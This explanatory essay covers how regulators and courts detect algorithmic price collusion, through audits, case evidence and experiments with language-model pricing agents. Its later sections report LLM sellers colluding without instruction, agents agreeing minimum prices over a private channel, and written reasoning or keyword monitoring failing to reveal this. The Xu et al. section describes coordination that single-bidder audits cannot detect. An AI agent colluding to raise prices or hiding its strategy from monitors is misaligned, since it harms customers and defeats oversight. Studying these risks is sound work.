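Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose checking whether a seller passed up profit that it could have had by changing its prices. Their measure is calibrated regret. For each price the seller charged, the auditor takes all the rounds in which it charged that price and finds the replacement that would have earned the most in those rounds, leaving rivals' prices as they were. Calibrated regret is the average gain per round from making all these replacements:

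regret = max over σ of (1/T) × Σ [profit at σ(pₜ) − profit at pₜ]

Here pₜ is the price in round t, T is the number of rounds, and σ is a rule that replaces each price with another or leaves it unchanged.

In the two-seller market, each seller earns 0.322 per round if both always charge 1.775. If one had charged 1.60 while its rival stayed at 1.775, it would have earned 0.353, so its regret is 0.031. Regret is zero if both sellers charge the competitive price. Hartline and colleagues call a seller "plausibly non-collusive" if its regret shrinks towards zero over time for at least one believable cost.

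Calibrated regret is stricter than a comparison with the best single price because it uses a separate replacement for each price. In one example, a seller can recognise customers who won't pay much. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. No single price would have earned it more, so the simpler comparison shows no missed profit. But the seller would have earned more by replacing 0.66 with 0.60, and calibrated regret includes that gain.

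The calculation holds rivals' prices fixed, so the threat of retaliation doesn't count as a reason for a high price. A seller fails the audit if it avoids price cuts because rivals would retaliate, or if it never noticed that a cut would be profitable. US law allows both kinds of behaviour, so regulators would need a new rule to penalise a seller for failing. Hartline and colleagues argue that such a rule would be workable because existing algorithms can keep regret low whatever other sellers do, so a firm could always comply. This partly answers Breyer's question about how a court could tell a firm to set its prices.

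### What the seller must record

For each round, the seller must log its price, how much it sold, and the probability that its program would choose each possible price. The auditor can use these probabilities to estimate how much the seller would have sold at other prices. If, in each round, the program had a 2% chance of charging 1.60, the auditor multiplies sales by 50 in the rounds when it charged 1.60 and counts zero in the others. Over many rounds, the average approaches what the seller would have sold per round at 1.60.

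The original audit required the program to have some chance of choosing each price in every round. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops this requirement, since a firm may have good reasons never to charge certain prices. For a price the program could not have chosen, the auditor assumes that sales would have been as high as at the next lower price the program could have chosen. This gives the highest estimate of regret consistent with the data, so a seller can't pass the audit by withholding evidence.

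In a market with 15 possible prices up to 1.97, each with at least a 1% chance of being chosen, the formula in the 2025 paper requires about 1.6 trillion rounds of data for the audit to distinguish a regret of 0.01 from one of 0.02 with 95% confidence. That number guarantees the result even in the worst case, but simulations in the same paper gave informative estimates with a million rounds.

Uncertainty about costs is a more practical problem. In the two-seller market, 1.775 would be the competitive price if each unit cost 1.35 to make instead of 1. Hartline and colleagues found the same problem with Q-learning agents that mostly settled at prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. One seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1, but about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, the seller would fail the audit if the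 auditor knew its true cost and pass if the auditor considered 0.3 plausible.

Hartline and colleagues deliberately leave intent out of the audit. They argue that courts can't read sellers' minds, so an auditor should ask only whether some plausible cost and beliefs would make the prices competitive. They imagine a seller who secretly flips a coin to decide whether to run a collusive or a competitive algorithm. If the competitive algorithm runs, the seller passes the audit, even if the auditor has evidence of the flip. The log covers only the algorithm that ran, and they prove that no auditor could use it to reliably estimate the seller's expected regret before the flip. For the same reason, a trained table and a hand-written rule would get the same audit result if they left identical logs.

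### Coordination that one bidder's record cannot reveal

*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) describes a way for bidders in an auction to collude without changing how often any of them makes each bid. Suppose two bidders each bid a random amount between 0 and 1, and the seller receives the higher bid. If they bid independently, the winning bid averages 2/3. If they always bid the same amount as each other, it averages 1/2, and the seller loses a quarter of its revenue. Each bidder's own record looks the same in both cases, with every amount between 0 and 1 equally likely.

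If two shops each hold a sale on half of all days and choose those days independently, a customer who checks both will find a sale on 75% of days. If the shops always choose the same days, the customer will find a sale on only 50% of days, although neither shop's own price history has changed.

Xu and colleagues prove that a test based on one bidder's history can't detect such coordination. A history of any length has the same probability distribution whether or not the bidder is colluding, so the test must flag colluding and honest bidders equally often. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate catches 5% of colluders, a likelihood ratio of 1, and collecting more data doesn't help. The proof requires the bidders to share a fresh random number in each auction. If the shared signal carries over from one auction to the next, each bidder's own bids become correlated over time, which a test can detect.

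Bidders can coordinate without exchanging messages during the auctions if they each combine a secret key with public information about the auction to produce the same random number. Somebody has to distribute the key, so this would be instructed collusion. But a weaker correlation between bids can arise without anyone planning it. Xu and colleagues had 20 language models bid under three different prompts each. After they removed what public information could explain, the bids of two copies of the same model had an average correlation of 0.053, while those of different models had almost none.

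Comparing bidders in pairs makes coordination easy to detect in simulations, but it is much harder to detect in a real market. Xu and colleagues examined 77,684 bids from auctions on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, where bidders compete to assemble blocks of transactions. Many pairs' bids were already correlated, partly because one operator may lawfully bid under several names. Even after the researchers removed pairs they could link to a common operator, a screen with a 5% false-alarm rate could flag only correlations above 0.81, or above 0.50 if they also removed pairs that bid at similar times. Longer records did not lower these thresholds.

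In simulations by Xu and colleagues, regret audits also failed to separate colluders from honest bidders. Random variation in the honest bids already produced some regret, and coordination added none. An audit lenient enough to pass the honest bidders would therefore pass the colluders too. Xu and colleagues conjecture that this holds generally but do not prove it.

This result is about auctions, and ordinary collusion can still show up in prices. For example, an investigator who knows demand and costs can see that the Q-learning sellers in the two-seller market charge more than the competitive price. But a seller whose own prices look competitive may still be coordinating with others.

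### A price series covers only the states that came up

Prices occasionally contain something close to a message. Nazzini and Henderson's *Overcoming the Current Knowledge Gap of Algorithmic “Collusion”* recounts that in 2013 the regulator of Alberta's wholesale electricity market raised concerns that firms were marking their anonymous bids so that rivals could recognise them. Machine-learning programs could identify the bidder with an average accuracy of 86%. After the regulator's report, firms appeared to randomise their bids, but within three months the accuracy was back to 82%. Deliberately marking bids would be much closer than charging a high price to the communication that US courts look for, but the bids alone would not show whether a person or a program had chosen to mark them.

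Most price series contain no such marks, and they show only how sellers responded to the prices that actually occurred. Suppose two sellers with the standard Q-learning tables both charge 1.78 every period for a year. Their programs have used one of the 225 states, and the prices don't show what the programs would do in the other 224. Both sellers could be following a trained table, a hand-written win-stay, lose-shift rule, or an instruction to charge 1.78 whatever happens.

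A cost shock or a mistaken price sometimes pushes sellers into a new state, which is why the German stations' responses to price cuts are useful. But an outsider can't choose when this happens or repeat it with everything else held constant. Strategy graphs and most of the other signs of training depend on what a program would charge in states that never came up. An investigator has to obtain a copy of the program and query it to find that out.

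## Code, messages and training records

Querying a pricing program can show what it would charge, but not whether anyone told it to charge that. Investigators look for evidence of such instructions in company records. In the clearest cases so far, poster sellers on Amazon agreed to stop competing with each other and then set up their pricing software to carry out the agreement.

### Poster sellers who automated an agreement

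David Topkins worked for a company that sold posters through Amazon's US marketplace. The company used commercial software that collected competitors' prices and applied the seller's pricing rules. According to the Department of Justice's *Information* (2015), the document that charged him, Topkins and people at rival sellers discussed prices and agreed to fix them and to adopt specific pricing algorithms so that their prices would move together. Topkins then "wrote computer code" that instructed his company's software to follow the agreement.

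Prosecutors needed the price discussions more than the code. The Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2015) lists the elements of the offence: a conspiracy existed, Topkins knowingly joined it, and it affected interstate commerce. The facts prosecutors said they could prove at trial included the price discussions and the decision to adopt particular algorithms, but not the code Topkins wrote. Because he pleaded guilty, no trial court had to examine that code. He also promised to hand over documents and testify in the wider investigation of poster sellers. The sales involved came to $575,000, and prosecutors recommended a $20,000 fine.

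The British case left a much fuller record, because one of the sellers reported the cartel and handed over its emails. GB eye made posters and supplied them to Trod, and the two firms also competed for shoppers on Amazon's UK site. Trod complained that GB eye was undercutting it. *Case 50223* (2016), the decision in which the UK's Competition and Markets Authority found that both firms had broken the law, reproduces many of the messages that followed. In the most important one, dated 25 March 2011, a GB eye employee told colleagues that Trod "have agreed not to undercut us on Amazon" and that he had agreed not to undercut Trod.

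The day before, he had run a rough forced-deviation test by hand. He lowered his prices on about five products to match Trod's, to see whether Trod had switched off its repricing software. Trod was still undercutting him, so he complained to Trod.

GB eye soon found updating its prices by hand too slow, and by mid-April it had repricing software of its own. The software normally undercut other sellers by 25 pence, but under "rule 55" it matched the price of the cheapest seller if the user had entered that seller's Amazon ID. GB eye entered Trod's ID. When Trod was cheapest at £3.99, GB eye also charged £3.99. When a third seller charged £3.75, GB eye could go down to £3.50, which the agreement allowed. Trod used different software and put GB eye on its "ignore list", so Trod's undercutting rule no longer applied to GB eye.

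The arrangement depended on that ID, so it failed in August 2012 when GB eye's software stopped retrieving sellers' IDs. The software could no longer recognise Trod and went back to undercutting it. The GB eye employee told Trod that a change at Amazon had caused the fault, and the two firms emailed for weeks about how to fix it. In October, GB eye set its software to match the cheapest seller, whoever it was. The employee expected this to lose GB eye sales to other competitors but keep the promise to Trod.

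The ID in rule 55 is strong evidence of an instruction, since the software had no way to single out Trod by itself. It doesn't prove an agreement, because GB eye might have decided alone to stop undercutting Trod, its largest independent online customer. The email of 25 March supplied the proof of an agreement.

Trod admitted the infringement, and the CMA fined it £163,371. GB eye received immunity for reporting the cartel. Both firms' programs followed rules that users had set, so neither firm could plausibly have argued that its software had learned to collude.

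### What prosecutors expect to find in the logs

In a speech on 14 May 2026, *Old Crime, New Code*, Daniel Glad, who leads criminal antitrust enforcement at the US Justice Department, argued that the paper trail "multiplies" when collusion moves into software. He said automated bids leave structured records, queries to a language model leave logs, and "every change in parameters is a timestamp". Mayer Brown's *Collusion by Code* (2026) describes the speech as one of the most detailed public statements on the subject by a senior official.

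Glad also expects more witnesses. Only a few executives might know about a traditional cartel, but engineers, data scientists, product managers and account managers may all know what a pricing tool does. The department paid its first antitrust whistleblower reward, of $1 million, in January 2026, so any of them may now have a financial reason to come forward.

Glad said that intent depends on what people knew and what they did with that knowledge, not on "who typed the code", though he added that he was not previewing a charging theory. On this view, executives who knowingly use a learning agent to carry out a price-fixing agreement are as liable as if they had written the pricing rule themselves. But he was mostly discussing competitors who share a tool or feed private data into the same model. If two firms train their own agents separately, their logs may record every setting that staff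 changed but no exchange between the firms.

The British case also gives some reason to doubt that the trail always grows. The GB eye employee told the CMA that he and Trod wrote to each other when something went wrong, and that a gap in the emails might mean everything was working as planned. A rule that worked perfectly from its first day might have produced almost no messages. One of Trod's two software suppliers also did not generally keep information about how Trod had used its repricing tool.

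### RealPage

The Justice Department and several states sued RealPage, the largest US supplier of rent-setting software for apartment buildings, in August 2024. They later added six property managers as defendants. The department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) summarises the claim that landlords unlawfully agreed to share private data through RealPage's software and to use the software to align their rents.

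RealPage's newest product contains three trained models. One predicts how likely a prospective tenant is to apply for a flat, and the other two predict how likely a current tenant is to renew. The software uses these predictions, among other inputs, to estimate supply and demand at a building and recommend a rent. None of the three models chooses a rent. The government's allegation about design instead concerns rules called "guardrails", which RealPage added to the software. The government alleged that these rules override the model in ways that tend to push rents above competitive levels.

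Suppose the model recommends raising a $2,000 rent by 3% one week and cutting it by 3% the next. Without a guardrail, the rent rises to $2,060 and then falls to $1,998. If a guardrail allows the full increase but limits cuts to 1%, the rent ends at $2,039, although the model's forecasts are the same. An expert who examined only the trained models would find nothing wrong, so an investigator needs the whole pricing system, including any rules that change the model's recommendations before they reach the customer.

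The government cited a phrase about a rising tide and ships, which both RealPage and landlords used, as proof that people understood the design. It alleged that they used the phrase to explain that the software would move rents in step with the market. The phrase is weaker evidence than GB eye's email, because a salesperson could use it about any product that follows the market.

Under the settlement, RealPage's software generally can't use competing landlords' private data when it recommends a rent. RealPage can train models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases. The three existing models can't distinguish areas smaller than a state. Any limits on rent changes must be the same for increases and decreases, and each landlord must choose its own. A monitor will check compliance for three years, which the government can extend by up to 18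 months. The government may also inspect documents and interview staff.

A judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage consented without a trial or admitting anything (Department of Justice, 2025, *Proposed Final Judgment*), so the judgment contains no finding about what the guardrails did or why RealPage wrote them. In October 2026 another federal court approved settlements for renters worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*).

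Other claims against RealPage continue. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that a group of states has asked the court to reject RealPage's argument that the federal deal leaves them nothing to sue over. The District of Columbia is also suing RealPage and several landlords. A jury trial in that case was set for March 2027, but Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* reports that the judge has cancelled that date.

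### Yardi and Project Nessie

Yardi sells competing rent-setting software. In December 2024 a federal judge in Seattle refused to dismiss *Duffy v. Yardi Systems*, holding that the allegations could amount to automatically illegal price-fixing. Glad contrasted the ruling with the dismissals of the two hotel-software cases. The Third Circuit has since revived one of those cases. The Seattle judge considered only the complaint, so the ruling did not depend on a review of Yardi's source code.

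The plaintiffs relied mainly on the data-sharing itself. They alleged that landlords gave Yardi confidential information knowing that the system would use it to calculate competitors' rents, and argued that this would make sense only if each landlord expected the others to do the same. Harrington (2026) quotes and disputes this argument in *A Data Analytics Company as the Hub in a Hub-and-Spoke Cartel*. A landlord can gain from better pricing advice whether or not its competitors subscribe. The landlord also reveals little to them, because they could hardly work out its data from the rents the software recommends.

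Source code could settle part of this dispute. An expert could trace whether one landlord's private data are ever used to calculate another's rent. If they never are, a case built on pooled data loses its central fact. If they are, the plaintiffs would still have to show what the landlords knew and agreed to. The expert would have to read the version that was running at the time, since a supplier may rewrite its product after someone sues.

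Messages are harder to interpret in cases involving a pricing company than in the poster cases. As Harrington points out, a pricing company's clients pay it to discuss prices, so an email about raising rents may be ordinary advice. Better evidence would be messages in which the company told each client that its algorithm would produce prices above the competitive level, urged the client to follow them, and made clear that it was telling competitors the same.

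The FTC's claim about Amazon's Project Nessie concerns one firm's software, which allegedly predicted where other shops would follow a price rise. Records of when Amazon switched the software on and off may be the key evidence here. The FTC alleges Amazon paused Nessie during its Prime Day sale and the holiday season, when it expected more outside attention, and turned it back on afterwards. Amazon has said it designed Nessie to stop its price matching from driving prices unsustainably low, and that it dropped the project years ago.

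A pause to avoid attention would be evidence of anticompetitive intent, which could help the FTC's case. But a shop might pause price rises during a sale because customers expect discounts, so a message or a witness would have to explain the dates. If the FTC is right about what Nessie was for, it would matter little whether the program learned its predictions from data, because somebody still decided that it should raise prices where rivals were likely to follow.

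### Why the absence of an instruction is harder to prove

One authentic document can prove that somebody gave an instruction, but it may not prove that the software carried it out. In March 2011 Trod checked why its prices had not changed, found that its software had apparently not saved GB eye on the ignore list, and had to add GB eye again. Investigators therefore also need the settings or prices that show the instruction took effect.

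A firm that says its agent discovered collusion has to show that no such instruction exists anywhere. Finding nothing in its files supports that claim only as far as the files are complete. Suppose a search would find an instruction, if there was one, with probability c, and would never find one where none existed. The likelihood ratio in favour of discovery after an empty search is then

1 / (1 − c)

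If the search had a 50% chance of finding an instruction that existed, an empty search is twice as likely when there was no instruction as when there was one. That ratio rises to 10 if the chance was 90%, and to 100 if it was 99%. If it seemed equally likely beforehand that the algorithm had learned to collude or been told to, an empty search leaves a 33% chance of an instruction in the first case, 9% in the second and 1% in the third.

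An investigator can only estimate c roughly, using changes that are visible from outside. If market prices show 40 abrupt shifts in how a seller responds to rivals, and the investigator can explain 36 of them from the seller's logs, the logs may cover about 90% of changes. The share is probably lower for deliberate instructions to collude, because staff would take more care to hide them than ordinary updates.

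### What a complete record would contain

The record has to cover every way a person could have put collusion into the agent. It also has to show which version of the agent set each price and when a person overrode it.

| Record | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Every version of the code and its settings | A rule like GB eye's rule 55, a minimum price, or a limit on price cuts |
| Reward function | A term for the rival's profit |
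| Training data and simulator | Prices from a period when a cartel was operating, or simulated rivals chosen because they punish cuts |
| Prompts | Wording that tells a language model not to undercut |
| Random seeds | Whether staff repeated the training until a run produced high prices |
| Training logs | A change partway through, such as a higher minimum price |
| Rejected versions | Competitive agents that the firm trained and chose not to use |
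| Release and override logs | Which version was running, and which prices a person set |

A random seed is the number a program uses to generate its random choices, so reusing the seed reproduces those choices. Seeds and rejected versions matter because a firm can get a collusive agent without specifying collusion. In Frick's experiment, 100 training runs ended with profit indices from about 0.10 to 0.60. A firm could run the same program 100 times, release the agent that scored 0.60 and delete the other 99. The collusion would still count as discovered by the agent, but the deleted agents, along with any note on why staff chose that one, would show that somebody saw the difference and preferred the high prices.

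Training data can hide an instruction just as well. An agent first trained to imitate GB eye's prices from 2011 to 2015 would probably learn to match Trod's prices, even if its code never mentioned Trod. An auditor would therefore have to know where the data came from as well as what they contain.

### Checking that the record is genuine

A firm could edit its records before handing them over. The standard protection is a cryptographic hash, a short string that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one character of the file produces a different string. Git, which many programmers use to store successive versions of their code, calculates each version's identifier partly from the previous version's identifier, so altering an old version changes its identifier and all the later ones.

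The owner could still rebuild the whole history with new identifiers. To prevent this, the firm would have to deposit each hash with an outside party, such as a timestamping service, on the day it created the file. An auditor could then confirm that the file had not changed since that date. The hash would not show whether the file was accurate or whether the firm had kept other files out of the record.

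Copies outside the firm's control help with the second problem. A software supplier may hold old settings, a cloud provider may have billing records for training runs the firm didn't mention, and a marketplace may have a history of every price the firm posted. An auditor can feed each past market state into the version that was supposedly running and compare its output with the price customers saw. If the table lists 1.78 for a state and the firm charged 1.85, either a different version was running or somebody overrode it. If the agent keeps learning after release, the auditor needs a saved copy from each update, because the table may have changed since the previous one.

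The strictest check is to rerun the training from the recorded code, data and seeds to see whether it produces the same agent. If it does, the records account for the agent, but the recorded reward or data may still contain an instruction to collude.

### When records are missing

In US federal civil cases, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs lost electronic records. It applies if a firm was in a lawsuit or expected one, lost records it should have kept for it because it did not take reasonable steps to preserve them, and cannot replace them from another source. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to repair the harm. The judge can also tell a jury to presume that the records were unfavourable to the firm, but only if the firm meant to deprive the other side of them.

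These conditions don't cover many of the records that would matter for a learning agent. Engineers routinely delete failed training runs to save storage, often years before anyone considers suing. A firm that never saved its random seeds hasn't lost anything it had a duty to keep. A court could still give little weight to the firm's claim that the agent learned by itself, because the firm would have little evidence for it. But the plaintiff has to prove an agreement either way, and gaps in the record often hurt the side with the burden of proof. Without a separate duty to log training, a firm has little legal incentive to keep a complete record, which might also contain damaging evidence.

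Jurors who assume the worst about deleted training logs may conclude that somebody told the agent to keep prices high, but they would still need other evidence that a competitor had agreed to it. However, destroying records to obstruct an investigation can itself be a crime.

The CMA faced similar gaps in the British poster case. It had no record of what the two firms said in their phone calls, but it did have messages from around the time of one call in April 2015. The firms had arranged to speak at 16:00. At 16:46 a Trod employee asked its software supplier to put GB eye on the ignore list, and at 16:59 the GB eye employee thanked Trod for resetting its end. The CMA inferred that the arrangement had stopped working and that Trod had repaired it. Trod's other software supplier had little information on past use, so the CMA could not rule out that Trod had used that software for the arrangement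 too.

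## Language models that set prices: prompts and written reasoning

GB eye's rule 55 left little room for interpretation, because the program only had to check whether a seller's ID was in its settings. A firm that prices with a language model gives its instructions in ordinary sentences, and nobody can predict the prices from those sentences alone. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024; last updated August 2026) mentions Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu as recent adopters of generative AI for pricing.

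A language model also starts with knowledge that a Q-learning agent lacks. Its training text probably includes economics papers, news about price wars and the published files of cartel cases, so it doesn't need a million periods of practice. It can write down its reasons before it sets a price, so an investigator can read them, whereas the earlier experiments offered only a table of numbers.

### Two prompts in the two-seller market

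Fish and colleagues had GPT-4 set prices for both sellers in the standard two-seller market. In every period, each copy of the model received its unit cost, the last 100 periods of prices, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written for itself the period before. It then wrote out its reasoning, new notes and a price. The researchers did not tell the copies the demand formula or that the rival was a computer program, and the copies could influence each other only through prices.

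Two prompts, P1 and P2, shared most of their text. Both gave the model the "TOP PRIORITY" of maximising the user's long-run profit and encouraged it to explore. P1 also contained an instruction not to take actions that undermine profitability. P2 allowed "risky or aggressive options" and stated that pricing below a competitor usually leads to more sales. Neither mentioned collusion, retaliation or price wars.

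The researchers ran each prompt 21 times for 300 periods, and both prompts produced prices above the competitive level of 1.47. P2 sellers charged an average of 1.69 in the last 50 periods. P1 sellers charged clearly more, in some runs more than the monopoly price, and their joint profits came close to the monopoly level. P2's remark about sales added no new information, since P1 agents answered correctly when asked whether undercutting sells more.

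When one firm used P1 and the other used P2, the P2 firm charged less and earned more. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the P1 experiment with GPT-5.2, and prices averaged 1.79. The profits correspond to a collusion index of about 0.43, so the behaviour persisted after two years of model development.

### Planting a sentence in the model's notes

The GPT-4 sellers' notes contained 88,419 sentences, of which only 239 mentioned a price war. Nearly all of those were about avoiding one, and about 60% came from P1 sellers. Because this is a correlation between words and prices, Fish and colleagues wanted to know whether the words had any effect.

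The researchers rewound each run to an early period and replaced one seller's notes with a single sentence another seller had written about avoiding price wars. Then they let the model choose its price again. Across 3,024 trials, the planted sentence raised the price by 0.039 on average, or about 9% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices.

The researchers acknowledge that deleting the old notes could also have moved the price. But they ran the same experiment with sentences about undercutting, deleting the notes in the same way at the same points in the same runs, and the price fell by 0.038. The deletion can't explain the 0.077 gap between the two experiments because it was the same in both, so the content of the sentences affected the price.

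The planted warning raised prices by 0.058 among P2 sellers but by only 0.020 among P1 sellers. Fish and colleagues think this suggests that P1 sellers were already avoiding price wars but seldom wrote about them. If so, an investigator who searched the notes for "price war" would miss most of the behaviour, because the phrase appears in about one sentence in 370.

In practice, the sellers responded only mildly to each other's price cuts. For every 0.10 that a rival cut its price, a P1 seller's next price was about 0.01 lower, and a P2 seller's about 0.002 lower. These are averages from ordinary play, and a large forced cut might have provoked a stronger response. Still, these responses are much weaker than those of the Q-learning agents that dropped to roughly the competitive price after a single cut. The sellers may have been writing about a threat that neither would have carried out.

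### Is "maximise long-run profit" an instruction to collude?

Any collusion that follows from P1 counts as discovered, because the prompt specifies neither a price nor a punishment and gives no weight to the rival's profit. A plaintiff could argue that P1 is effectively an instruction to collude, since two sellers maximise long-run profit by charging high prices. But shareholders also ask managers to maximise long-run profit, and a Q-learning agent with a discount factor of 0.95 is designed to do the same.

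Results from other models support that reading. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) gave a shortened version of P1 to four models in a market with four sellers. The profit-based collusion index was 0.79 when all four sellers ran Claude and 0.24 when they all ran DeepSeek. If the sentence specified collusion, the two results would probably have been closer.

The words "long run" don't work like a discount factor either. Fish and colleagues changed prompt P2 to say that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later. That should have made sellers more willing to cut prices, but the average price over 12 runs was 1.685, compared with 1.689 before the change. The sellers' notes were also 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars. Perhaps mentioning the future made the model write more about it, even though the new wording favored earlier profit.

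*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) compares a plain request for profit with an open request to collude. The sellers used a small version of DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, in 20 runs for each prompt.

| Prompt | Average price | Collusion index (profit) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | 1.67 | 0.44 |
| Maximise profit and collude | 1.78 | 0.61 |
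| Maximise profit and avoid collusion | 1.90 | 0.19 |

With the plain prompt alone, the average index was more than two-thirds of the average with the open instruction. The 95% confidence intervals for the two averages overlap, so it would be hard to tell from a seller's profits which of the two prompts it had.

The last row shows that a line in the prompt may not protect a firm. The small model was told to avoid collusion, but it charged customers more and earned less, apparently because it priced badly. Larger models may do better. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, a similar line brought prices down to between 1.03 and 1.05, barely above cost. A prompt that forbids collusion is therefore decent evidence of what the firm wanted, or wanted others to think it wanted, but it is poor evidence of what customers paid. A model's own assurances are no more reliable, such as ChatGPT's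 answer to Fish and colleagues that it would not lead a merchant into collusion.

By contrast, a firm that tries both prompts in a simulator, sees the difference and keeps P1 has chosen collusion without writing it down, as did the designer who knowingly picked 15 prices. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* would go further and treat the mere use of such a model as implying an intention to collude, unless the firm can show from tests that its agent competes. That would spare regulators from interpreting prompts, but it would also put the burden of proof on sellers whose models happen to compete.

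### Prompts that no person wrote

In the studies described so far, a person wrote every prompt. Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, had a language model write the prompt's strategic advice. Two GPT-5.2 sellers competed in four simulated markets under a shared prompt that began with no such advice. After each round, another copy of GPT-5.2 read the sellers' records and rewrote the advice without quoting specific prices.

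After three rounds, the prompt told sellers to hold a steady position relative to their rivals, avoid ties, and stop testing higher prices after a couple of weak results. The second version had also advised them to "ratchet" upward when competitors raised prices. Total profit did not change significantly, but each seller's profit moved closer to the monopoly level and prices became steadier. The experiment was small, and the improvement was barely statistically significant.

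An investigator who found that prompt in a firm's files might mistake it for a manager's strategy memo. The usual definitions don't quite fit, because the prompt specifies coordinated pricing but no person wrote that into it. The case looks more like instruction because Tian describes the rewriting model's task as maximising aggregate profit, and the model worked from both sellers' records. A person who sets that goal comes close to including the rival's profit in the reward. A firm that improved its prompt using only its own profit could more plausibly claim that the model discovered the strategy.

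### Comparing what models write with what they do

If a model's written reasoning reliably described its pricing, a regulator could look for collusion by reading that reasoning. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested whether it does, using nine models in two-seller markets and eight of those nine in three-seller markets.

They drew two diagrams for each two-seller run. For the first, a separate language model read the reasoning and listed its causal claims, such as that the competitor's price affects the seller's own. The second used only the numbers from the run, with an arrow from one quantity to another if past values of the one helped to predict the other. They scored the reasoning's faithfulness from 0 to 1, with higher scores when the diagrams agreed more closely.

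The published collusion scores for two sellers need correcting. Lee and Park give profits of 0.183 at the competitive price and 0.316 at the monopoly price, but the demand formula gives 0.223 and 0.337. This makes their scores too high, and single rounds reach 1.16 on a scale where 1 is the most two sellers can jointly earn. The second column below gives the corrected scores. The three-seller benchmarks are close to what the formula gives, so those scores don't need correcting.

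| Model | Two sellers, published | Two sellers, rescaled | Three sellers | Faithfulness, two sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.94 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.86 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | −0.14 | 0.10 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | −2.90 | −1.57 | 0.67 |

Lee and Park report that collusion weakened in all three of the leading companies' models when a third seller joined. After rescaling, only Sonnet's score clearly falls, while GPT-5's hardly changes and Haiku's rises. There were only three to five runs per prompt with two sellers and three with three sellers, too few to put much weight on any of these changes. For example, Sonnet's three-seller score under the plain profit prompt was 0.41, with a standard deviation of 0.69.

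The comparison with faithfulness is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the benchmarks being exact. Sonnet colluded most and Llama sold below cost, yet their reasoning was about equally faithful. GPT-5 had the most faithful reasoning and still priced above the competitive level. A regulator who treated a mismatch between a model's written reasoning and its prices as the warning sign would have flagged Llama and passed GPT-5.

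A high score is easy to get, though, because the two-seller diagrams contain only the seller's price, its rival's price, the seller's sales and its profit, and the demand formula links these however the seller behaves. A model that writes down these obvious links will do well. Across the nine models, the correlation between collusion and faithfulness was −0.30, which is far from significant, but nine models are too few to rule out a moderate link.

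Lee and Park also checked whether the models' written reasoning matched their prices. They used keywords to classify each round's reasoning as competitive, cooperative or neutral. They classified each price as competitive if it was below the rival's last price, cooperative if it was above, and neutral if it was close. The two Claude models had the closest match, so a reader might have spotted the coordination from the text. But the measure compares totals over 300 rounds, so a model that wrote about cooperating in 100 rounds and priced cooperatively in 100 different rounds would get a perfect score.

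### The word "collusion" in the notes

Lee's experiment had more runs, 20 for each of 11 combinations of models, and tested what happens when competing firms use models from different suppliers. The sellers ran the cheapest versions of Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek, with reasoning set to the minimum. Each period, every seller wrote a plan and an insight of up to 40 words. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

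| Model | Periods in which its notes mention collusion | Average price when all four sellers use it | Collusion index (profit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 33.9% | 1.51 | 0.24 |
| Gemini | 23.2% | 2.29 | 0.72 |
| Claude | 20.8% | 1.91 | 0.79 |
| GPT | 0.1% | 2.62 | −0.15 |

The word counts cover all the markets in which each model appeared, so they don't correspond exactly to the prices. Even so, an investigator relying on a keyword search would have suspected the model with the lowest prices first and ruled out the one with the highest. GPT's index is negative because its prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers left. Its notes contained no profit calculation, only a rule to keep its prices near its rivals' prices.

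DeepSeek's notes are particularly unhelpful because they describe the result as tacit collusion both in the half of its own markets that settled near the competitive price and in the half that settled higher. Gemini's sellers got stuck at 3.00 in four of their 20 runs and earned less than half the competitive profit, but their notes describe this as a stable cooperative equilibrium. Lee treats the notes as description, not as evidence of why the models priced as they did, which seems right.

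In mixed markets, the index varied widely with the models competing. DeepSeek sellers reached an index of 0.24 when competing only with each other, but two DeepSeek sellers facing two Gemini sellers reached 0.87 with the same prompt. Gemini opened at a higher price than any other model, and its partners settled just below it and took more of the profit. A court looking for the seller that raised the price would therefore find one that gained less from the increase. When all four models competed, the index was close to zero. The results for individual pairs are uncertain, since none of them remains significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

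Every Gemini seller in every run opened at 3.00, and every Claude seller at 2.50. Two firms using the same model could therefore post identical prices on their first day without any contact. Such matching prices are even weaker evidence of an agreement than usual, although a firm that knew its rival used the same model might have expected the match.

### Agents that can write to each other

In all of these experiments, the sellers communicated only through prices. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents, each told to maximise its own profit, could also communicate through a private channel. They began colluding almost at once. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would cover which niches. By the third round, the agents had explicitly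 agreed on minimum prices.

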